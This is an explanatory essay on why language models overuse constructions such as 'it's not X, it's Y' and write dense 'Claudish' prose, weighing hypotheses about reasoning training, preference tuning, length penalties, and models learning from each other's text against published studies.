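In May 2026, Eryk Salvaggio argued in *It's Not Just X. It's Y*, an essay in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, that the style of a model's reasoning carries over into its answers. The essay describes two friends trying to remember which day they saw a weird dog. One suggests Thursday, but the other was out of town then. They try Wednesday, a friend's birthday, because they saw the dog on the way to the party. Then they remember that the party was on Friday. Each "it wasn't X, it was Y" brings them closer to the right day, whereas a model that stopped at its first guess would have said Thursday. Salvaggio suspects that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards models for writing out such corrections, and that this is why "It's not X, it's Y" is so common.

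Suppose a model has to find the two-digit square number whose digits add up to 13. Its reasoning text might read: "36? No, that gives 9. It's not 64 either, that gives 10. It's 49." An automatic checker checks only the 49 and gives the full reward. Training then makes the whole successful attempt more likely, including the rejections. According to the hypothesis, the model may then tell a user "The answer isn't 64, it's 49", although the user had never thought of 64.

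A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts explicitly reject a candidate, and that these attempts succeed 80% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If training simply kept the successful attempts and discarded the rest, the share with a rejection would be

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.56 ≈ 29%

That is a modest rise, but further rounds on harder problems could add to it.

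A rejection that contributed nothing could still spread if it happened to follow good reasoning. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, compares a model in reinforcement learning to an athlete who wins a few important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

Elimination explains some forms of negative parallelism better than others. In "It's not 64, it's 49", the writer replaces a wrong candidate with the right one. But "not just X but Y" keeps X, and "Y rather than X" rejects X only after giving the answer, whereas someone working it out would reject X first. Salvaggio's argument can explain these last two forms only if the habit spread to them from forms that are useful for reasoning.

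The essay contains no measurements. It also says little about how wording that RLVR rewards in reasoning text gets into answers, the step that most needs evidence.

### Did the habit arrive with reasoning models?

If the hypothesis is right, complaints should have begun after the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI dates those models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024. Nobody seems to have traced the first complaint about "not just X but Y", so we can't tell from the complaints which came first.

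Counts of the phrases suggest that at least some forms predate reasoning models. In Pew's sample of web pages, most of the rise in negative parallelism had happened by mid-2023, more than a year before o1, although the sample probably included few of the earliest pages. The UltraFeedback answers, also from 2023, came from non-reasoning models such as GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a rater, favoured the answers containing "not only X but Y". That doesn't prove that the models overused the form, but raters could have encouraged it before reasoning models existed.

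It is harder to tell whether reasoning models contributed to the later growth. The number of company documents containing "it's not just X, it's Y" doubled in 2024 and again in 2025. But ChatGPT's default model until August 2025 was GPT-4o, so many of the people who used ChatGPT for such documents were probably not using a reasoning model.

The gap between GPT-4o and later reasoning models in their use of "rather than" fits the hypothesis better, but those models also differ in age and training. A fairer comparison would use two versions of the same model, only one of which had learned to reason. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares such pairs, Qwen2.5 models and versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but for a different purpose. Nobody has published a count of negative parallelism in the answers of such a pair.

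### Reasoning on and off

Users can switch reasoning on and off in many models, so researchers could easily ask the same model the same questions both ways and count the phrases. No one seems to have published such a test for negative parallelism. Peng and colleagues ran their five commercial models at the default reasoning settings, as did Zamaraeva and colleagues with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

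If a model copies phrases from the reasoning text it has just written, switching reasoning off should make them rarer. But if RLVR has changed how the network writes in general, the phrases should persist, because the same network writes the answer either way. A clear drop would therefore support the reasoning hypothesis, but finding no change would not rule out Salvaggio's version of it.

Researchers have tested the related question of how often deliberation itself shows up in answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 model configurations 2,415 questions about images, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They used another model, Seed-2.0-Pro, to check the final answers for draft analysis, self-correction and similar traces, not counting concise, polished explanations. The table shows the share of answers with such traces for five of the configurations.

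| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 1.9% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

All 25 configurations showed more deliberation in their answers with reasoning off, averaging about 22%, compared with 3% with it on. Deliberation seems to reach the answer mainly when the model has no separate place to write it. These percentages are higher than ordinary users would see, because Wang's team chose questions that tended to provoke these failures, focusing particularly on answers written with reasoning off.

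*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked for any visible step of inference before the final answer. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash included at least one in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. This is a much broader measure, since a single equation counts as a step. Users also often want to see the working.

The working that models wrote in their answers was useful. When Lei and colleagues told five models strictly to give only the final answer to open-ended questions, the share of answers without working rose from almost zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Stock phrases seem to matter much less for accuracy, since Antislop training to reduce them hardly changed Gemma's accuracy in mathematics, although the two studies used different models and questions.

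### What rewards for correct answers do to the prose

The hypothesis also predicts a rise during RLVR. Tülu 3 showed no clear rise, but it doesn't write separate reasoning text.

Wang and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B. They trained versions of each with reinforcement learning on mathematics, logic and document questions, with reasoning off. One version was rewarded only for correct answers. Another could lose up to a tenth of the reward for a correct answer if a second model found that the answer contained leaked deliberation, repetition, contradiction or empty reasoning. The table shows how often two of these faults appeared in the answers.

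| Model and fault | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, visible deliberation | 25.8% | 33.8% | 24.5% |
| 8B, visible deliberation | 23.4% | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| 4B, repetition | 33.0% | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| 8B, repetition | 25.3% | 36.3% | 15.2% |

Rewarding only correctness made both models' answers more deliberative, even though no rater had expressed a liking for that style. This is the best published support for the first half of Salvaggio's argument. The penalty then reversed the increase but slightly lowered average accuracy on ten other benchmarks, from 77.9% to 76.0% for the 4B model and from 79.6% to 78.9% for the 8B model. Much of the extra deliberation was apparently unnecessary, which is consistent with 1a3orn's point about red socks.

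The experiment provides less evidence about the second half of the argument. With reasoning off, these models could work things out only in the answer, so the reward acted on the answer directly. Wang and colleagues did not report how the trained models answered with reasoning on, which would have been closer to a test of transfer. They also counted visible deliberation, which would not have included a negative parallelism in an otherwise polished answer.

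### Reasoning text and answers side by side

Open-weight models show their reasoning text, so researchers can compare it with the answers. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes reasoning text in which a model assumes a wrong value, detects the inconsistency and backtracks, while its final answers are fluent and unified. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that words typical of reasoning, such as "wait" and "but", appeared an average of 106 times per response across 6,023 responses, and that 37% of them were "wait".

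Salvaggio's essay lists "wait", "suppose" and "alternatively" among the words that RLVR should encourage. If the whole reasoning style spread to answers, finished essays would be full of "wait", but readers complain about "tapestry" and negative parallelism instead. The hypothesis therefore needs a reason why negative parallelism would carry over when "wait" mostly doesn't.

OpenAI's o3 answered users in ordinary English even when its reasoning text was very strange. 1a3orn quotes a passage of that reasoning that includes the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions" and repeats some of them more than ten times. A single network can evidently keep two very different styles apart.

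Later training may filter the style, which would explain why "wait" is rare in answers, though this is speculation. Raters would notice "wait, let me recompute" in a cover letter and mark it down, whereas "This isn't a career change, it's a homecoming" could pass for good writing. RLVR would then produce the habit, and preference tuning would remove the parts that raters disliked. Both leading hypotheses would be partly right.

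A more direct test would be to check whether the rejected X appears in the reasoning text before the answer. Peng and colleagues found that in 74 of 307 uses by models, nothing in the context had given the reader a reason to consider X, compared with only 4 of 33 uses by people. If those unprompted Xs are left over from reasoning, most of them should appear as candidates in the reasoning text. For example, when a model tells someone that the problem is "not the CPU, but disk I/O", its reasoning text should already mention the CPU as a possible cause. If X usually first appears in the answer, leftover reasoning can't be the explanation. Open-weight models would make this easy to check, but no one has published the result.

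### Looking thoughtful without thinking

An answer can also imitate deliberation with no reasoning text behind it, because raters like the effect. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that disavowing a stronger claim is an easy way to seem careful, and a writer can do that without having considered the claim. Boggia notes that Roman orators staged corrections to seem credible, whereas reasoning models correct themselves to be more accurate. The wording may be the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a correction in an answer whether the model ever considered the rejected idea.

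Even reasoning text contains much deliberation that does not change the answer. Li and colleagues studied nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems and estimated at each step whether the model had internally settled on an answer and whether the text had reached one. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, deliberation continued in the text after the model had apparently settled on an answer, and that answer did not change during those steps. These percentages are approximate because the study measured indirectly when a model had settled.

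Wang and colleagues also counted what they call performative reasoning, which includes analysis that adds no information and evidence that doesn't support the conclusion. With reasoning off, 28.2% of GPT-5 Nano's answers contained performative reasoning, but only 2.1% contained leaked deliberation. So its answers often looked like reasoning but rarely showed traces of a draft. But the category also includes bad arguments, which may account for some of the 28.2%, since GPT-5 Nano got only 31% of the questions right. AI judges were also less reliable at recognising performative reasoning than leaked deliberation.

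Evidence from reward models and AI judges makes this reply more plausible. Peng and colleagues found that several preferred Mandarin corrections even when nobody had suggested the idea being corrected. Training on such preferences could make a model use the construction more often even if it never wrote any reasoning text. It would also explain how "not just X but Y", which rules nothing out, could become common before September 2024.

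"Rather than" is the hardest phrase to explain by raters' tastes alone. GPT-4o also went through preference tuning, but it used the phrase no more often than people did in 2019. If raters' tastes are the whole explanation, developers must have changed their preference data or trained more heavily on it between GPT-4o and the later models. They have published too little about either for outsiders to check.

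## Does training on mathematics and code make the prose dense and hard to follow?

Developers now devote much of a model's later training to mathematics and code, and some people think this has made the models' prose harder to read. The evidence is indirect. Recent models overuse several constructions that slow readers down, and a small model trained under a penalty on length shifted toward shorter constructions. But nobody seems to have compared models that differ only in how much mathematics and code they were trained on.

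### What Claudish looks like

The complaint is mostly about coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent of this kind works on a program for long stretches, running commands and reading the results, before it reports to the user. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, describe its style as full of explicit contrasts, metaphors of gates, boundaries and load-bearing structure, and compounds ending in "-shaped" or "-gated". Here is an invented specimen, with a translation:

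- *Claudish:* Deploy is gated on the schema bump; the retry path is load-bearing.
- *English:* We can't release the program until someone has updated the structure of the database. Other parts depend on the code that retries failed requests, so don't remove it.

The blogger Werner Robitza (2026), who uses Claude Code at work, sorted the style into three levels. The mildest consists of stock phrases such as "Honest caveat".

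The next level consists of compressed half-sentences in which nouns serve as adjectives. Robitza received one that began "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". It seems to mean that the functions managing a study need a limit, so that a frozen study can't block a direct link. Another answer included the phrase "a real fleet-storm collapse", which few readers could interpret without an explanation.

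The third level affects whole documents. If a person corrects a report and asks Claude for a new version, Claude may write it for someone who has read the old one. Robitza's examples include a section title with a cause described as "misstated", findings marked "Retracted", and a table of changes at the top. None of this helps a new reader, who never saw the mistake.

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, points out in the university's *Q and A with the Experts* that many of the words already existed in technical fields. Claude draws on more of these fields than any one reader is likely to know. Deng also thinks that people who learn the style can understand an agent's reports immediately, so part of the difficulty may be that readers haven't learned it yet.

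Deng and colleagues built an online translator between Claudish and plain English, which completed 100,747 requests between 22 August and 2 September 2026. They described each direction of translation, had two GPT models generate examples from those descriptions, and trained an adapter for a very small open model on the examples. The translator therefore reproduces the team's idea of Claudish and can't be used to measure how Claude writes. The team has not yet tested whether readers understand the translations better.

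### Writing for a reader with the same context

A model's *context* is all the text it can see when it writes, including the user's request, the files it has opened and its own earlier messages. An agent that has spent two hours on a fault may start calling one sequence of events "the stale-lock path". The label is short and exact for any reader with the same context, such as the model a few steps later, but a user who reads only the final report won't know what it means. If training rewards the model for fixing the fault and for using few words, it doesn't penalise the unexplained label, but it does penalise the extra words needed to define it.

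This would explain undefined compounds and clipped sentences. It could also explain Robitza's third level, because the old draft is still in the context when the model writes the new one. Robitza suggests, more specifically, that models learn mainly from code edits, where describing only the changes works well. Robitza also found the style more common after Claude had been working alone for a while, but the "fleet-storm" answer came after a single turn.

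In September, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude described Claude Opus 4.6 as the last model that wrote well before a decline, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026). Later models trained more heavily on mathematics and code, and also practised writing technical explanations for other AI models extensively. The engineer considered this practice the main cause of Claudish. A language model can process far more information at once than a person can, so an explanation that suits a model may be much too dense for a human reader.

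The engineer's remedy was to reward clear, simple explanations more as training on mathematics and code increases. The engineer said Anthropic had found a better balance in Opus 5.5, but that the problem remained difficult. This is the most informative statement from inside a company, but the report of it contains no measurements. OpenAI has explained why its models mentioned goblins, but doesn't seem to have published a similar explanation for dense prose.

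### Six features that slow readers down

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether models overuse constructions that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. The quoted examples come from models in the study.

| Feature | Example | Why it can slow readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "verified red" | Unexpected words take longer to read |
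| Long dependencies | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" | Readers must remember "cat" until they reach "is" |
| Object relative clauses | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Readers must work out which nouns belong together |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | Readers must reclassify the word |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use a subject's nature to predict the rest of the sentence |

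Several of these also save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and a programmer who writes that a fault "bites" doesn't have to explain what it does. Clark and colleagues distinguished object relative clauses with "that" from those without it, because a model that compresses its prose should omit the optional "that".

They measured rare sequences both by counting adjacent word pairs that never occurred in a large reference collection and by checking how poorly a simple statistical model predicted each word from the two before it. They also adjusted dependency length for sentence length, since long sentences have more room for long dependencies.

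The study covered 14 models: four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and five small open models from the Llama and Olmo families.

| Setting | Models | Texts per model | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 10 conversations, up to 12 replies each | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | 9 | 5 sessions, up to 11 user messages analysed in each | Stack Exchange |
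| Essays | 14 | 70 essays | 2,934 high-scoring essays by US school students |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user in the chat and coding settings. In the coding sessions, the researchers analysed only the last thing a model wrote in reply to each message. This excluded working notes written between commands, so any density they found was in text addressed to the user.

### Translating into Japanese and back

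Human texts differ from the models' in subject as well as style, so Clark and colleagues compared the models' sentences with paraphrases of roughly the same meaning, made by machine-translating each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If "calendar it" came back as "put it in your calendar", the model had used an unusual verb when a plainer wording was available. When a feature became rarer after the round trip, the models had overused it relative to these paraphrases.

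In all three settings, nearly all of the nine larger models used more unseen word pairs and less predictable wording than the paraphrases did. They also tended to use nouns as verbs more often, and to pair lifeless subjects more often with verbs that normally describe living things. They tended to use more object relative clauses without "that" and fewer with it, which suggests a preference for leaving it out. In chat and coding, they mostly had more stacked nouns and longer distances between grammatically linked words.

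This method is biased because translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording. A human essay would probably also lose some of its rare phrases when translated into Japanese and back, but the researchers report no test on human texts. Japanese also has no equivalent of the relative pronoun "that", so whether the word appears in the paraphrase depends partly on the translation program. However, texts from the two Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little or not at all on most of these features. If the translation program were responsible for the whole result, those texts should have changed as much as the others.

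Comparisons with people gave similar but less complete results. All nine larger models used more rare word sequences than people did, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs for living things. That result comes only from student essays, because the researchers had no human figures for these features in other settings. The students were in grades 6 to 12, and an experienced adult writer might also use more unusual word combinations. Most of the nine models also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more object relative clauses without "that". The human baseline for conversation was subtitles, which are a weak comparison because film characters rarely discuss topics such as mortgages or money market funds.

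### Differences between models and settings

The Olmo results are the most relevant to training because the three versions have the same size and developer. The features were more common in the ordinary assistant than in the base model, and most common in the reasoning model, which overused them about as much as the much larger commercial models did.

That would fit with training for reasoning making prose denser. But the versions were also trained on different example answers and preference data, and an error in the researchers' software gave the reasoning model different opening instructions from the other assistants. The base model wrote only essays, so the full progression can be seen only in essays.

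Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across the features and settings, and in eight of those the margins of error did not overlap. This agrees with the Anthropic engineer's opinion of the model and with Graphite's analysis of web articles. Franzen reports that Graphite's measure of how much a model's word use differs from people's was 19% lower for Opus 5.5 (0.052) than for Opus 5 (0.064). A company can evidently make prose less dense while keeping the model capable, though Anthropic has not published exactly what it changed.

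The effects were smaller in the essays. Dependencies were not longer than in the paraphrases, and only two models showed a significant difference in stacked nouns. Clark and colleagues suggest that compression develops over a long exchange, whereas each essay answered a single request. That would fit Robitza's impression that Claude's prose deteriorates as it works. But the essays were also school assignments, which call for a particular kind of writing and give a model few technical details to compress. Comparing the first and last replies in the chat sessions would be a better test because the setting would stay the same, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

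The study shows that recent models overuse most of these features relative to paraphrases, and some of them relative to people. It did not test readers' comprehension, so it does not show how much harder the texts are to understand. Few readers would struggle to understand some of the phrases it counted, such as "the job you hate", and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some object relative clauses are much less difficult than others.

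### A penalty on every token

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested one possible cause. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. If the description listed a man, a book, some children and the act of mailing, the model could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both were correct, but the first is one token shorter. The reward was

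reward = c × f − λn

Here c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if it is a single properly formatted sentence, n is its length in tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. The researchers tried λ = 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, each with and without the usual penalty β for moving away from the starting model. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 24 runs.

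The predicted effect follows from the same formula as in preference tuning. If the short version saves Δ tokens, training to the optimum multiplies its odds by exp(λΔ/β), where λ is the penalty per token. With β = 0.04 and a saving of one token, a short version that started at 50% should rise to 56% at λ = 0.01, 68% at λ = 0.03 and 92% at λ = 0.1. A small penalty per token can therefore change a model's grammar considerably.

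The model chose short versions more often as λ increased. Without the β penalty, every run with a positive λ ended up almost always choosing them. In sentences such as "knew (that) the answer was wrong", the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time. People tend to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

The preference also spread to "sure (that)" and "so (that)", which were not part of the training. It spread much less to unrelated constructions. The researchers tested four, and only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only without the β penalty. The model did not start to prefer "to catch the train" over "in order to catch the train", although this would have saved two tokens. The researchers also plotted how predictable the wording was in answers to 40 unrelated prompts from the starting model and all 24 trained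 versions, but their conclusions rest on the sentence choices.

The experiment tested a length penalty, but not the wider explanation. It involved no mathematics, programming or long sessions, and it did not measure whether the model began to stack nouns or use them as verbs. The runs without a length penalty are slight evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers is enough to make prose denser. With λ = 0 and β = 0, the model's final preference for short versions ranged from 0% to 100% across runs. Wang and colleagues likewise found that small models rewarded only for correctness became more repetitive. Some additional pressure seems necessary, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it comes from the limited amount of text a model can keep in its context.

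### Did developers simply ask for shorter answers?

A simpler explanation is that companies rewarded or requested brevity directly, perhaps because users complained about long answers. In a popular Reddit post from July 2026, quoted in mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, a user guessed that Claude's jargon came from "an effort to be concise".

Anthropic has changed Claude Code's standing instructions at least once to reduce verbosity. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes complaints about worse answers to three changes, including that one. The company had resolved all three problems by 20 April, before Robitza's post and the Reddit thread. Clark and colleagues also ran their coding sessions in a different program, Pi, with its default instructions, and still found the dense features in September. The April instructions can't explain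 those results, although training that rewarded short answers could.

Other users have complained that answers became longer. The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (2026) collects Reddit posts from August about Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT burying a one-line answer under paragraphs of jargon. A site devoted to AI's faults is not a neutral sample, but the complaint is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on length, since a penalty on every token should shorten the whole answer. The engineer's explanation fits the complaint better, because a model that learned to write for other models could produce dense sentences and still write too many of them.

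The second experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because its penalty directly rewarded brevity. A better test would train versions of one model on the same mathematics and code, with and without a length penalty, and with either people or other models judging the explanations. It would also help to know whether other companies trained their models to write for AI readers, since the GPT, GLM and Kimi models shared many of the features.

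A length penalty also doesn't explain negative parallelism well. "It's not the cache, it's the parser" has more than twice as many words as "It's the parser", so the penalty should make the construction rarer. A better explanation is that the model writes as if the reader shares its context, and it may have just ruled out the cache, as in Salvaggio's account of elimination.

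## What other causes have been proposed?

Other proposals concern how a model starts writing the phrases before anyone rewards them, or how the habit passes from one model to another. Juzek and Ward (2024) listed possible causes of overused words, including the training data, the network's design and raters' preferences, and thought that several probably contribute. Most of the proposals are compatible with preference tuning also being a cause, since it can only amplify phrases that a model already produces.

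### Putting off the hard word

Several experts told Oremus that negative parallelism could be a by-product of predicting one token at a time. A vivid description is hard to choose, and "not just" postpones the choice. In "The new library is not just a building. It's a promise to the next generation," for example, the model can write the obvious word "building" before it has to choose "a promise to the next generation."

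1. After "The new library is", the model needs a description. There are many candidates, such as "a landmark" or "a gamble", and each suits only some libraries. "Not just" suits nearly all of them.
2. After "not just", the model needs something that a library obviously is. "A building" is likely and safe.
3. After "not just a building", readers expect a second half, so "It's" is easy to predict.
4. The second half has to go beyond "a building", which makes a grand word like "promise" much more likely than it was at the start.

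But a safe continuation doesn't automatically become a common one. If a network predicts perfectly and the software picks each word with the predicted probability, the model will write "not just" exactly as often as its sources do. Something has to favour the likelier words. One possibility is a temperature T below 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them all to add up to 100%. Suppose "not just" has a probability of 4% and each of 96 direct descriptions has 1%. With T = 0.5, the probability of "not just" becomes

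0.04² / (0.04² + 96 × 0.01²) = 0.0016 / 0.0112 ≈ 14%

At a temperature of 0, the model would write "not just" every time, although direct descriptions had 96% of the original probability.

This example treats each description as a single token, but many descriptions start with "a", which is also a safe word after "is" and delays the choice of noun. So it isn't obvious that "not just" is the easiest way to delay that choice.

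In the version Oremus reports, the model hedges between an obvious word, which prediction favours, and a clever one, which is more likely to earn a high rating, so this explanation also depends on preference tuning. An explanation based on prediction alone would be an alternative to preference tuning, but it fits the evidence poorly. Base models only predict, and Peng and colleagues ran theirs at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.7, where the effect should be visible. In all five families, the base model still used the Mandarin construction less than the version after SFT.

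Juzek and Ward also used several Llama models to measure how predictable 10,000 biomedical abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions of them were. If chatbots simply chose the most predictable wording, their prose should be more predictable to a base model than human prose is. The two were about equally predictable to the Llama 2 base model, with scores of 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's (lower means more predictable). ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable to the chat version of Llama 2, at 0.89 compared with 1.05. They were also more predictable to the Llama 3.1 base model, but only by 0.02. These scores cover whole abstracts, so they are weak evidence about any particular phrase.

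The proposal also can't explain "Y, not X" or "Y rather than X", because the model has already written Y by the time it reaches X. Those two forms rose the most in the research papers that Zamaraeva and colleagues studied. To test the proposal on "not just X but Y", a researcher could run one model at several temperatures. If the phrase were no more common at low temperatures, that would count against the proposal.

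The essay *Metannoying* (2026) gives a different explanation based on prediction. Models learn the meanings of words from their contexts, and opposites appear in similar contexts, as in "I like hot coffee" and "I like cold coffee". According to the essay, a model can't work out the opposition internally, so it writes out both terms. But the terms in a negative parallelism often aren't opposites, as with "building" and "promise". Current models also adjust their representation of each word to the sentence around it, and they can easily name the opposite of "hot".

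### Advertisements and motivational writing

Another possibility is that models learned the figure from advertising and motivational language. Oremus mentions the pizza slogan and a saying that the football coach Vince Lombardi popularised in the 1960s, "winning isn't everything; it's the only thing". Bloggers have blamed the mass of web copy written to attract clicks. The training data could have included plenty of it, since over 60% of the data for early models like GPT-3 came from web crawls, according to McGill University. In 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, Sean Goedecke suggests that models may have picked up the dash in a similar way, from classic literature.

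A large supply of advertising in the training data doesn't by itself explain why an assistant would use advertising style in an ordinary answer, because a model also learns which style belongs to which kind of text. A base model continuing an encyclopedia article should write like an encyclopedia. Preference tuning could explain it, since if raters liked upbeat, polished answers, tuning would favour that style and the phrases that come with it.

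Juzek and Ward looked for words that ChatGPT overuses in four large collections of mostly human text. The table shows uses per million words for five of the 21 words they studied.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts | arXiv abstracts | News and transcripts | PubMed abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
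| showcasing | 30.2 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

They concluded that the training data probably isn't the cause. That seems right for "delves", which was at least 57 times as common in ChatGPT's abstracts as in any of the collections. It is less clear for "boasts", which was more common in the news collection than in ChatGPT's abstracts. None of the four collections consists of advertising or motivational writing, so the comparison hardly tests this proposal.

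Boggia's Italian texts are slight evidence against the idea that negative parallelism comes from promotional pages in the training data. Without special instructions, Claude used it less in promotional texts than in arguments or speeches, although there were only 12 texts of each kind. A stronger test would be to train two small models on the same data, but leave the promotional pages out for one of them, and then tune both the same way. If both models used negative parallelism equally often, those pages would not be the source.

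### The English of the annotators

The journalist Alex Hern suggested in an April 2024 Guardian column that the models learned "delve" from examples that African workers supplied. Hern claimed that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. AOL republished the column as *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*.

This proposal is a more specific version of the preference hypothesis, with SFT as a second route. Zina Ward suggested more generally in Science Friday's *‘Delving’ Into The ‘Realm’ Of AI Word Choice* (2025) that the preferences of workers in the Global South were probably "filtering through" to the models.

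Juzek and Ward checked Hern's claim in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties. They found no variety in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. But "delve" appeared only once or twice per million words in their news and Wikipedia collections, so even a country that used it three times as often would be hard to identify from a million-word sample.

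Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, used a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" appeared 1.47 to 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023. It was most common in Asian varieties of English, including Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English. Neither Nigeria nor Ghana ranked near the top.

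So "delve" doesn't seem to be distinctively Nigerian. Hern's narrower claim could still be true, because Nigeria could rank below Malaysia but above Britain and the United States, and business English may differ from news. The collection also includes text published after ChatGPT's release, which may have affected the ranking.

Experiments with raters haven't settled the matter either. The mostly African participants in Juzek and Ward's second experiment slightly preferred texts with more overused words, but the experiment had no comparison group from elsewhere. In the first experiment, participants in India tended to reject the abstracts that began with "delve". The word is relatively common in Indian news, so being used to a word evidently doesn't guarantee a preference for it.

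The proposal explains negative parallelism even less well. Hern was writing about vocabulary, and African English is an unlikely reason for Chinese companies' models to overuse *bushi X, ershi Y*. Researchers could test this by showing the same minimal pairs to raters in Nigeria, India and the United States. If all three groups had the same preferences, the annotators' variety of English would not explain the habit.

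### Models that learn from other models

Rival companies' models share many stock phrases, and one reason may be that they learn from each other's writing. Elyas Masrour, an engineer at Pangram, told Oremus that this makes a habit very hard to remove. Newer models learn from model-written text in web pages and supervised fine-tuning examples, and AI judges may then reward the phrases it contains. Tuhin Chakrabarty called this "a very vicious loop".

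The best evidence concerns SFT. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of two models had written a text. It was right 96.5% of the time for Llama and Gemma, two open model families. After the researchers fine-tuned the base versions of both on the same ChatGPT-written conversations, a classifier was right only 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also did the reverse, fine-tuning one base model, Qwen2.5, separately on answers by Llama and by Gemma. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time, so each had picked up characteristics of the model it imitated.

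Sun and colleagues also looked for similarities between commercial models. They trained a classifier on texts by five models, then had it assign texts by a sixth to one of the five. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. That would be expected if Grok had learned from ChatGPT's text, but the two could also be similar because their developers used similar data or raters. The method also can't show which model learned from the other. For example, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic data, but ChatGPT is unlikely to have learned its style from Phi-4.

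Copying can spread a habit, but it can't start one. Let r be a model's rate of using a phrase, as a multiple of the human rate. Suppose a share s of the next model's training text comes from the current model and the rest from people, and that later training multiplies the rate by a. Then

next r = a × (1 − s + s × r)

With a = 1, the phrase becomes less common with each new model. If half the training text comes from a model that uses the phrase three times as often as people do, the next model uses it twice as often, and the one after that 1.5 times. With a = 1.5, a first model trained only on human text would use the phrase 1.5 times as often as people, and later models would gradually approach three times. In this simple model, the loop doubles the first model's rate, but only if something else, such as preference tuning, keeps raising it.

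AI-generated text probably makes up less than half of pretraining data. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite found about half of the new web articles it took from Common Crawl, an archive developers often use for training, to be AI-generated. But training collections also include older pages and books. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the share can be much higher.

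Chakrabarty fears that a model will reach a point where it "just cannot write without" negative parallelism. Em dashes have nearly disappeared from Claude Opus 5.5's writing, which suggests that developers can break such a loop, at least for a punctuation mark. A model that had never learned from AI-written text or AI judges but had the habit just as strongly would count against the proposal. The earliest chatbots had few other models to learn from, so any stock phrases they already overused must have come from elsewhere.

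### Questions that call for distinctions

Chatbots may also use negative parallelism because of what people ask them. Someone who asks whether a cold winter disproves global warming needs to hear that climate is a long-term average, not one season's weather. In online discussions, some people have suggested that models imitate how people answer such questions. Much of the apparent overuse would then come from comparing chatbot answers with texts that weren't written to correct a misconception. This proposal competes most directly with preference tuning as an explanation, because it doesn't require raters to like the phrase.

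Boggia's figures for human writing offer some support. Answers on Stack Exchange contained about seven times as much negative parallelism as encyclopedia articles, although false matches may have inflated the difference. The Mandarin comparison is also open to this objection, because the human texts were written for different prompts.

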